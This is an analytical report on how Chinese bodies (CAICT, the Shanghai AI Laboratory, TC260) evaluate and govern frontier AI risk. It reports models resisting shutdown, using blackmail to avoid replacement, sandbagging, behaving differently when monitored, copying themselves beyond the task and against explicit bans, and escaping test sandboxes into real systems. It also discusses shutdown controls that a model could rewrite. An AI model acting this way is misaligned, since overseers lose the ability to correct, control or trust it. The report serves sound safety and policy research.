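| Safety and security within AI models | Safety and security of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
| AI used for safety and security work | Agents that automate security tasks |
| AI infrastructure | The "autonomy rate" of AI coding |

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July 2026, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. Coding models are again the clearest link to frontier risk. Most of the other examples concern whether a product is secure and dependable, which is what companies in MIIT's industries need to know. The announcement gave few details, so the smartphone or agent tests may include some misuse questions. But a company could earn a certificate in this round without having its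 model tested for loss of control.

A separate set of tests launched in April 2026 is even more clearly about products. It covers "skills", packaged modules that let an AI agent use outside tools, data and services. According to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of technology news, CAICT will assess whether skills run reliably, whether users can control how agents call on them, and whether the skills comply with the rules. CAICT divided these areas into 15 indicators and more than 70 items. The problems behind the tests included high costs as well as unclear limits on what an agent may do.

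CAICT also summarises its findings in ways that make it hard to judge how severe a problem is. In April 2026, a CAICT official told a forum that the world's mainstream language models still had "15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address, according to the World Internet Conference.

### Why loss of control is a medium-to-low priority

The think tank that acknowledged loss of control in November 2025 but gave it a medium-to-low priority was CAICT. In its 58-page report, CAICT proposed ranking risks by three variables: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Concordia AI describes the result:

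| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already visible in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Loss of control or self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
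| Low | Limited in scope | Not specified | Proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

The ranking puts chatbot data leaks above an event of "very high" severity. This makes sense for an institute deciding what companies should fix this year, because companies can act on data leaks now, while nobody yet has a reliable method for controlling a system more capable than its supervisors. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation in case capabilities advance.

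But the method can give too little priority to severe, improbable risks. If planners multiply likelihood by severity, a severe enough risk can outrank a more common one even when it is improbable. CAICT's third variable then lowers its priority because the technology is immature. Low maturity could equally be a reason to start early, since safety research takes years and a dangerous system might not leave that much time.

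CAICT's own research also makes the "low near-term likelihood" less certain. Two months later, CAICT described experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests. It also cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of runs to avoid replacement, and research suggesting that some models behave more safely when they detect a test. These situations were artificial and none amounted to a real loss of control, but they showed early signs, in existing systems, of the behaviour that CAICT proposed to monitor.

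More surprisingly, Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November report, although Yu Xiaohui had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT did discuss loss of control, which it considered unlikely, so low likelihood can't explain the omission. The subject may belong more naturally to other ministries, but CAICT didn't give that as a reason.

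### What companies promised through AIIA

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT had drafted. The companies included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety so far, but noted that they are not binding.

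The companies promised to set up safety teams and manage risks throughout development, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their models, and advance frontier safety research. secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a cybersecurity site's copy of CAICT's announcement, gives the more detailed July 2025 version in Chinese and English. Under this version, companies should have specialists attack a model (red teaming) before each release or update. They should also watch for people corrupting the training data and tell the public about a model's limitations.

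Most of these promises let each company set its own standard. Companies choose their own "risk baselines", for example, and the text doesn't require a company that crosses them to stop development or withhold a model. The passage on testing names industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as areas to examine, but not weapons. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks. Three Chinese companies signed those too, but according to AI Frontiers, none had fulfilled them by the second half of 2025, although compliance was uneven worldwide.

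CAICT followed up on the AIIA commitments by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk and pointed to the frontier safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples to follow. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, and by January 2026 the number of signatories had grown from 17 to 22.

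These disclosures show that companies responded to CAICT, but the companies wrote them themselves. Until somebody checks the 43 practices, they are more reliable as evidence of what companies are willing to say than of what they do. When CAICT announced the July 2025 version, it said it would use tests to help put the commitments into practice. Six months later, it was still describing sandbox trials and work with third parties as future ways to verify the disclosures.

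CAICT launched the July 2025 version at CnAISDA's meeting during WAIC in Shanghai, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. This version added a promise of international cooperation and included a request that companies assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". It didn't mention loss of control. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent from the second.

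### How CAICT's work fits the three views

CAICT's own work supports the control view. In November 2025 CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks and found that they use similar methods, but that foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests put more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In January 2026 CAICT listed its own benchmark as an example of content security testing that helps companies stay within compliance limits. Its examples of testing for dangerous capability thresholds were a group of American AI companies and METR, an American evaluation organisation.

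Still, CAICT fits the industrial half of the control view better than the political half. Politically sensitive content is one part of a broad benchmark, and a model's score doesn't decide whether it can launch. Much of the testing helps companies improve and sell their products, as one would expect from an MIIT institute.

The coding round is the best evidence for the capacity view. CAICT built a large test for a real frontier risk, obtained worrying results for leading Chinese companies and published the overall findings. It has not yet shown the same ability in other areas. When CAICT discussed how to test for deception, it recommended disguising tests as ordinary tasks and monitoring a model's written reasoning, but every example came from foreign companies and researchers. Published results on the deception and loss-of-control risks that CAICT added in 2026 would support this view much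 more strongly than their inclusion in a framework does.

The representation view explains the commitments better than it explains the tests. CAICT's test questions are in Chinese, and it recruits Chinese companies that want to impress customers at home. By contrast, the July 2025 changes to the commitments dealt with subjects that foreign governments care about. CAICT launched the new version, with an English text, in front of foreign experts, and reported afterwards that international colleagues at the conference had "highly appreciated" the companies' voluntary safety work.

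## What the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk evaluations found

CAICT has added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published results on both. In July 2025 it reported results for 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. It found none dangerous enough to justify halting development, though several needed stronger safeguards. The tests are good evidence that the laboratory can measure some frontier risks. Its conclusions about how dangerous the models are have less support, mainly because it chose the cut-off points itself and based them partly on the scores it was judging.

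### The framework behind the tests

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, and they released version 1.0 during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. It covers four kinds of risk, according to AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Misuse means people deliberately use a model to cause harm. Loss of control includes both a gradual decline in human oversight and systems that actively undermine it. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks come from a poor fit between AI and existing institutions.

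A technical report from the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies the framework to real models. Evaluators start with an "E-T-C" analysis, which breaks a threat into three parts:

- The deployment environment is where the model operates, including the tools and access it has.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. This could be a criminal, or the model itself if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend.
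- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

The evaluators then draw a red line and a yellow line. The red line is an unacceptable outcome, such as an AI system causing real-world destruction through cyberattacks. The yellow line is an early warning, usually a score on a test. Models that don't cross the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers can deploy them normally while monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower.

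### One cyber test from scenario to zone

In the simpler of the laboratory's two cyber tests, the threat source is a malicious user with some technical knowledge who wants help attacking systems with known weaknesses. The environment is an isolated computer with standard security tools and an internet connection. The capability combines security knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use.

The laboratory measured that capability with CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The laboratory gave each model one run per task, with up to 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

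DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 10 of the 40 tasks. The laboratory converted that into a safety score and compared it with the yellow line:

- Success rate: 10 ÷ 40 = 25 percent
- Safety score: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75
- Yellow line: a safety score of 0.6, which a model crosses by solving more than 16 tasks
- Zone: green

All the other models scored lower, so they were green too. But 40 tasks is a small sample. If the tasks were a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, 10 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 14 to 40 percent, and the yellow line is at 40. An attacker could also try each task many times. The laboratory acknowledged some of this uncertainty when it wrote that it couldn't rule out that frontier models had already crossed the line.

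### The July 2025 results

The 18 models were all available by 10 July 2025. Six came from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. The laboratory ran most of the open models on its own hardware and accessed the others through the companies' ordinary online services.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Zone it reported |
|---|---|---|
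| Cyber offence | Hacking-competition tasks and simulated attacks | Green for all models |
| Biological and chemical risks | Laboratory problem-solving, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changes of opinion in people and in other models | Yellow for most models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Honesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Green for most, yellow for some |
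| Uncontrolled AI research and development (R&D) | Differences in behaviour when a model is told it is or isn't monitored | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Copies a model made of itself while running a service | Green for most, yellow for some |
| Collusion | Fraud by several AI agents working together | No zone |

None of the seven areas concerns political content, which the CAC's pre-release review and broad evaluation suites such as BAAI's both cover.

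For the second, harder cyber test, the laboratory built a benchmark called PACEBench with 15 scenarios. Nine involved a single known weakness, three involved several computers, one was a complete multi-stage attack and two had active defences. Models had five attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 41.7 percent, close to the yellow line of 50 percent, while the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 13.3 percent. No model completed the multi-stage attack. Some broke into the first computer but couldn't use that access to reach the next one. Models also did worse when the network included computers with no weakness to exploit, because they wasted effort on them. These were the limits of models in mid-2025, and later models may have overcome them.

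The biological and chemical results were more worrying. In one test, models had to find deliberate errors in lab protocols. Human experts scored 38.4 percent, while o4-mini scored 45.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6. On a second test, of lab troubleshooting, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 percent and experts scored 79.0. The Shanghai AI Laboratory set its yellow line at the experts' average error rate on the two tests, 41.3 percent. o4-mini's average error rate was higher, at about 45 percent, so it stayed narrowly in the green zone. The laboratory warned that models might already be past the line if testers tried harder to bring out their abilities.

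On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, every model beat the expert score of 60.5 percent, though that score came from only two experts. Many models also answered questions they should have refused. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8 percent of requests in one set of biological hazard scenarios, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on refused 95.6 percent. Refusals were even rarer in a set of openly harmful chemistry questions, where Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3 percent.

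The laboratory combined models' knowledge and refusals into one score for hazardous biology, with a yellow line at 55 percent. In the published figures, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b are on the safe side of that line, but the laboratory said only that it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models. This caution was justified, because in earlier studies the laboratory cited, models that did well on such questions gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. Testing whether models help people would require human volunteers, and the laboratory ran no such test for these risks.

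To test persuasion, the laboratory recruited 8,913 volunteers to each discuss topics such as nuclear power, plastic packaging and AI in court sentencing with one of ten models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model that was secretly trying to change their mind, and rated it again. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 63.1 percent of participants in the intended direction, and Qwen-2.5-72b moved 41.1 percent. The laboratory set the yellow line at 60 percent, so only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it in the test with people.

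The laboratory's conclusion that most models were in the yellow zone depends on a second experiment, in which ten models tried to persuade another model, o4-mini. Eight of them passed 60 percent. But o4-mini was much easier to persuade than people were, and the laboratory warned against using models as stand-ins for humans. The human experiment had no comparison group that talked to a neutral assistant, so some of the change in participants' opinions may have come just from discussing the topic.

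#### Self-replication

For self-replication, the laboratory put an AI agent in charge of an online service that had too many requests to handle. It told the agent to restore the service to health and gave it a manual for the computer cluster, but didn't tell it to copy itself. Starting two more copies was enough to fix the problem. Each model had ten trials:

| Model | Trials with at least one new copy | Trials with more copies than needed | New copies across all trials |
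|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| QwQ-32b (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% | 43 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Engineers normally deal with an overloaded service by adding copies, so copying alone is little evidence of loss of control. Excess copies are stronger evidence because the model used resources that its task didn't require. The laboratory's safety score accounts for this by combining how often a model copied itself with how many more copies it made than the task required. Several Alibaba models scored below the yellow line.

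The laboratory then repeated the test with four model set-ups, telling each agent not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. Under this ban, o4-mini copied itself in only 20 percent of trials, and in 30 percent when the laboratory also threatened to shut it down if it failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b, with its reasoning mode off, still did so in 90 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial, but the laboratory rated its risk as minimal because it never made too many copies. That rating is hard to accept, because obeying explicit limits is a large part of staying under human control.

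#### Deception and uncontrolled AI R&D

The laboratory tested honesty by asking models neutral questions to find out what they "believed", then pressuring them to say something else. Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to its earlier answer in 93.5 percent of usable cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.2 percent. DeepSeek-V3 was still rated green, despite contradicting itself in more than half of cases, because the yellow warning applied only below 40 percent.

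To test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide its ability, the laboratory told models to answer a set percentage of questions correctly and checked how closely they complied. This shows whether a model can underperform on request, which matters if somebody wants to cheat an evaluation, but not whether it would do so on its own initiative. The scoring formula also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it can't produce a safety score below about 0.85, so no model could reach the yellow line at 0.4.

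Under the heading "uncontrolled AI R&D", the laboratory tested whether models behaved more safely when told that someone was monitoring them. The name is misleading, because the laboratory didn't test whether models could do AI research. Most models showed little difference. With DeepSeek-R1, however, multi-turn attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 13 percent of the time when the model was told it was being monitored and 35 percent when told it wasn't. This gave it a safety score of 0.78, below the yellow line of 0.8. In the report's summary, the laboratory nevertheless states that no model crossed the yellow line in this area. It gave more weight to a second experiment, which it considered closer to real AI development. In that experiment, models judged the safety of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no such pattern.

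### What changed in version 1.5

In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models that the first report had not covered, eight of them Chinese. The 13 included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and models from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, but none from DeepSeek. One reason for the update was METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months.

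The update covers five of the original seven areas, with no new tests for biological and chemical risks or for collusion. The gap in biology and chemistry is unfortunate because the laboratory had been least able to rule out serious risk there.

| Area | New work | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | PACEBench grew from 15 to 32 scenarios | In the hacking competitions, models still failed tasks that needed long planning |
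| Persuasion | Newer models tried to persuade other models | Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones |
| Strategic deception | Training on slightly contaminated data | Contamination of 1 to 5 percent made models dishonest in unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | Agents that build up their own memory and tools | Agents sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools |
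| Self-replication | An agent under a persistent threat of termination | Some models showed dangerous failures, including behaviour aimed at survival |

The contamination result is probably the most useful for developers. A company that fine-tunes a model may not notice that a few percent of its data is bad, and the damage may appear in subjects it has no reason to check. The work on agents brings the R&D category closer to how companies now use AI. In this work, the researchers watched agents running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous AI agents, interact on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and found no clear decline in safety.

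Version 1.5 also tests ways to reduce the risks, which the first report mostly left to developers. For cyber offence, the researchers set an attacking model against a defending one to make the defender better at repairing weaknesses. For persuasion, a new training method cut models' opinion shifts by up to 62.36 percent without harming their general abilities. This protects AI agents from manipulation, but it doesn't make a persuasive model less persuasive to people. Removing some of the contaminated training data improved honesty only slightly, and Liu and colleagues found that telling agents to be safe gave "only superficial protection".

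The two versions are difficult to compare directly because the models and several of the tests changed. The summary table in version 1.5 also has no column for risk zones, unlike the one in the first report.

Version 1.5, which AI45Lab lists as current, appears to be the latest. The laboratory has also released DeepSight, a set of tools that includes the benchmarks behind its reports, so other testers can repeat at least some of the work. Few other Chinese state-affiliated bodies make this possible.

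Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, now runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The reassuring green results of July 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models.

### How the method compares with Western ones

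Frontier safety frameworks began in late 2023 with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A later list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. The Shanghai framework also uses thresholds that trigger safeguards. The main difference is that Anthropic's policy sets out what Anthropic will do with its own models, whereas the laboratory's zones are advice to other companies that never agreed to follow it.

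The technical methods are very similar, partly because the laboratory borrowed many of them. It ran much of the testing on Inspect, software from the UK's AI safety institute, and took CyBench, the honesty test and most of the biology questions from outside researchers. AI Frontiers described the evaluations as building on global best practices. The shared tools and tests make the results easier for foreign researchers to interpret and would help with the mutual recognition of tests that some Chinese experts want. The borrowing also fits the representation view, but the large human experiment and PACEBench fit it less well because they required a lot of original work.

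E-T-C addresses a weakness in company frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that many companies concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do and pay less systematic attention to where it is deployed. The laboratory considers deployment when it designs a test, but the final score often doesn't reflect it. DeepSeek-R1 would have the same CyBench score of 0.75 whether people used it through a closely monitored service or downloaded it and ran it privately, although a developer would have far less chance to stop an attack in the second case.

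Another common gap is the failure to search for risks that nobody has listed yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework zero on this point because the framework had no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. The laboratory's tests also start from a list of known areas, though version 1.5 shows that the laboratory can add new threats within months.

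The laboratory's limited access to tests and models is a more serious problem. It couldn't use some of the more hazardous private question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and it had to test closed models through services that might contain hidden safety filters. The results may therefore understate what those models could do without filters.

### Why the zones are less reliable than the scores

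The laboratory also trains AI models, but neither round includes its own, so it has published results for competitors without comparable results for itself. The results don't show an obvious national bias. Alibaba's models did worst on self-replication and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest refusal rate in the biological hazard scenarios, while Anthropic's models scored highest on persuading people and on the harder cyber test. Including the laboratory's own models would still be the simplest way to address any concern about bias.

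The thresholds are a bigger problem. For most areas, the laboratory proposed its yellow lines "based on our empirical evaluation", that is, after it had the scores. It called them preliminary and said better ones would require more detailed study of the threats. Some have a clear rationale, such as the use of expert performance for laboratory work, but others look arbitrary. For example, the laboratory gave no detailed reason for setting the CyBench line at 40 percent instead of 25, which would have put DeepSeek-R1 on the line.

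The red lines are even vaguer. The laboratory announced that no model had crossed one, but it also said that its methods couldn't properly test for this in five of the seven areas. For those five, the announcement means only that the laboratory saw no sign of a crossing in tests that weren't designed to detect one.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, placed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the rate at which Chinese models recognised the test had risen from near zero to almost that of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

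A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, which could affect the laboratory's own results, especially in the version 1.5 test where an agent faces termination. DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently when the laboratory told it that it was unmonitored, which suggests that this was already a problem in 2025. A newer model might work out whether it is being monitored without being told.

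### Whether anyone has acted on the results

No developer is publicly known to have changed a model, and no regulator to have delayed one, because of the laboratory's findings. Even the finding that Alibaba models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication led to no known response. By contrast, some American companies were acting on their own frameworks at about the same time. The July 2025 report noted that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and that Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

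Chinese developers have since taken some steps of the kind that the yellow zone calls for. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and new limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi in October. These steps may reflect growing concern in China about frontier risk, but no public evidence connects them to the Shanghai tests. The laboratory might have more influence through formal standards, because its director, Zhou Bowen, co-authored version 1.5 and chairs WG9.

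## How TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework treats severe risks

TC260 writes national standards, which gives it a formal route to developers that the Shanghai AI Laboratory lacks. It sets out its view of AI risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework, and has published a new version every September since 2024. Loss of control got one sentence in the first version, but in the third it appears in the preface, the governing principles and all three classes of risk. TC260 now describes some severe risks precisely enough for engineers to test for them, but its early countermeasures were much weaker than its descriptions, and Chinese officials say that important tests are still missing.

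### Three versions in three years

The framework sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, such as invented facts or poisoned training data. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or use it carelessly. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, and also include AI escaping human control.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
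|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | The same three, with separate entries for agents and for AI in robots |
| Place of loss of control | Last of the ethical risks | A governing principle, and first among the principles for trustworthy AI | A governing principle, a flaw in models, a cause of cyberattacks and a derivative risk |
| Countermeasures | Technical measures for each risk, and guidelines for each type of user | Adds emergency shut-off mechanisms and guidelines for each stage of a system's life | Technical measures for each class, trial schemes under supervision, and guidelines for each stage |
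| Risk grading | Called for, without levels | Three factors and five levels | The same three factors, with an annex on grading |
| Annexes | None, but a closing table pairs risks with measures | Includes principles for trustworthy AI | Risk grading, management of agent risks, and principles for trustworthy AI |

The CAC has guided the work throughout, but the lead drafters have changed. CNCERT organised version 2.0, according to the CAC notice that Geopolitechs translated. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies it does not identify.

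### The countermeasures in versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, half of them inherent and half from applications. The closing table gives the technical countermeasure for each, so readers can check whether the remedy fits the problem. For the severe risks, it often doesn't:

| Severe risk | Technical countermeasure in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
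| People use AI for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs |
| People use AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles | Remove features that people might abuse, and trace who ends up using the system |
| AI becomes uncontrollable | Equip AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, with emergency controls |

The cyberattack measure mostly protects models from tampering, which won't stop an intact model from giving malicious code to a criminal who asks for it. The measure for uncontrollable AI covers too few places. TC260 described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans, and this could start in a company's research centre as easily as in a power station.

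The weapons measures are better. Elsewhere in version 1.0, TC260 also told developers to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. Sheehan and Singer quote almost the same instruction from version 2.0, published a year later. In that version, TC260 changed its description of the risk, warning that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through models that look up outside documents before they answer. Filtering the training data would not keep a model from finding those documents.

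Version 2.0 was stronger on loss of control. Its annex on trustworthy AI said that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which are real countermeasures if the AI system can't interfere with them.

Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the dangers of open-source models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer rightly call unsatisfying. Assessing inherited flaws doesn't address criminals who deliberately retrain a model. In version 3.0, TC260 went further and specified prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to the state television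 interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

### How risk grading works

Version 1.0 called for tests that depend on a system's level of risk, but did not list the levels. Version 2.0 named five, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the system's application scenario (what people use it for), its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use.

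TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt this scheme, so there is no single official table for converting the factors into a level for every product. The hypothetical example below follows one system at an electricity company as the company expands the system's role. The levels are plausible but not official.

| What the system does | Factor that changed | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|
| Answers engineers' questions about repair manuals in one office | None (starting point) | Low |
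| Recommends repairs to live equipment at one substation | Scenario | Moderate |
| Switches that equipment on and off without asking an engineer | Level of intelligence | Considerable |
| Controls every substation in a province | Scale | Major |
| Controls the national grid | Scale | Extremely serious |

The company could use the same underlying model at all five stages, but the risk level rises because mistakes become more harmful, people have fewer chances to catch them, and more customers depend on the result. Under version 3.0, the safeguards should become stricter at each stage. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the new version puts more weight on matching measures to the level of risk.

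Grading by use makes sense for most commercial products, but it works poorly for a powerful model that its developer is still testing. Such a model has no customers and no sector regulator. Even if it could break into other organisations' computers, two of the three factors would point to a low risk level, and only its level of intelligence would point to a higher one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines avoid this problem because they apply to what a model can do.

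TC260 had a similar but less developed approach in 2024. It proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, whatever their use, and requiring protection from design through maintenance, but it didn't specify the threshold.

### Models that resist shutdown or hide what they can do

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) starts from AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The preface warns that this shift makes cyberattacks more automated and that failures online can spread to the physical world. Its longer-term concern is that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

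In version 1.0, TC260 described uncontrollable AI as something that might happen "in the future". The preface to version 3.0 describes self-improvement as a trend that is already visible, but gives no measurements. Version 3.0's governing principles also include research into shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks, and prompt action against risks to human survival. The corresponding principle in version 1.0 mentioned national security, the public interest and individual rights, but not human survival.

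The change in classification may matter more to engineers. Version 1.0 put loss of control among ethical risks, next to discrimination and changes in the traditional social order. Version 3.0 lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" as a model safety risk, in the same group as hallucination and weak safeguards. To finish a task, a model may take permissions or resources without authorisation, get around protections, deceive the people testing it, hide its real ability or refuse instructions. Developers can test for each of these behaviours, but there was much less to test in the old wording, which included AI becoming self-aware.

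A separate box gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any company:

- A model told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on with its task.
- A model that recognised a test performed worse on purpose or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model trying to raise its test score used weaknesses in its environment to escape isolation and enter real outside systems.

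The first example resembles the shutdown experiments on OpenAI's o3 that CAICT had described in January. It also shows a weakness in version 2.0's "one-click control", because a switch is useless if the model can rewrite the program that runs it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety evaluations work.

The third example appears to draw on incidents at American companies in the summer of 2026, which Cao (2026) describes in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, an article for the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*. In late July, OpenAI confirmed that models including GPT-5.6 Sol had used an unknown vulnerability to leave a test environment and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during cyber tests, and Meta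 reported a similar case. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious, a model tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code.

TC260 published version 3.0 about six weeks after the British report, which suggests the committee can take in new evidence quickly. But the evidence came from foreign developers and testers who chose to publish it. The box would have been stronger with results from Chinese models.

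CAICT has since done some work of this kind. Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, writes in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that CAICT tried to reproduce the behaviour and found that some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. Hu doesn't name the models or say how often they did this, so outsiders can't compare the result with the British one.

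### Autonomous cyberattacks and the agent annex

Version 1.0 treated AI cyberattacks as attacks by people using AI. Version 3.0 keeps that risk and adds a second, in which an agent given a legitimate task breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and attacks on its own. TC260 warns that the worst cases could cause sudden, large-scale incidents.

Another box explains how this could happen. Models have become better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, and users give them access to networks, programs and files. If the test environment is poorly isolated and nobody monitors it in real time, faulty reasoning leads directly to real operations. This explanation doesn't assume that the model wants power. Hu likewise argues in Xinhua that apparent deception can cause real harm even though it doesn't prove human-like intent.

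TC260 also lists four more general kinds of agent risk. They are easiest to see in an agent that pays a company's invoices:

- Identity and permissions: a thief steals the agent's login details, or the company gives it access to more accounts than it needs.
- Planning: the agent misunderstands an instruction, or an outsider redirects it to a different goal.
- Tool use: a program that the agent relies on returns false bank details.
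- Memory: false information stored in one session affects payments in later ones.

Most of these risks extend ordinary computer security problems, in which an outsider attacks the system or an administrator misconfigures it. They are probably more common than attacks an agent starts by itself, and companies already know how to reduce many of them.

The annex on managing agent risks, new in version 3.0, takes up nine of the 48 pages of Chinese text, while the technical countermeasures for all three classes of risk take up about six. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributes the new emphasis to the real-world effects that agents' actions in virtual space now have. The annex also supports the state's industrial policy, since companies are more likely to buy agents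 if they know how to limit what can go wrong.

### Where state interests enter the text

Political control is most explicit in the first version, where TC260 listed threats to "ideological security", national security, and citizens' lives and property under content risks. Version 3.0 warns that prompt injection and unsuitable training data can lead a model to produce "illegal information". In China that term covers political speech as well as material such as instructions for fraud, so a company could follow this part of the framework by improving its political filtering, its defences against criminals, or both.

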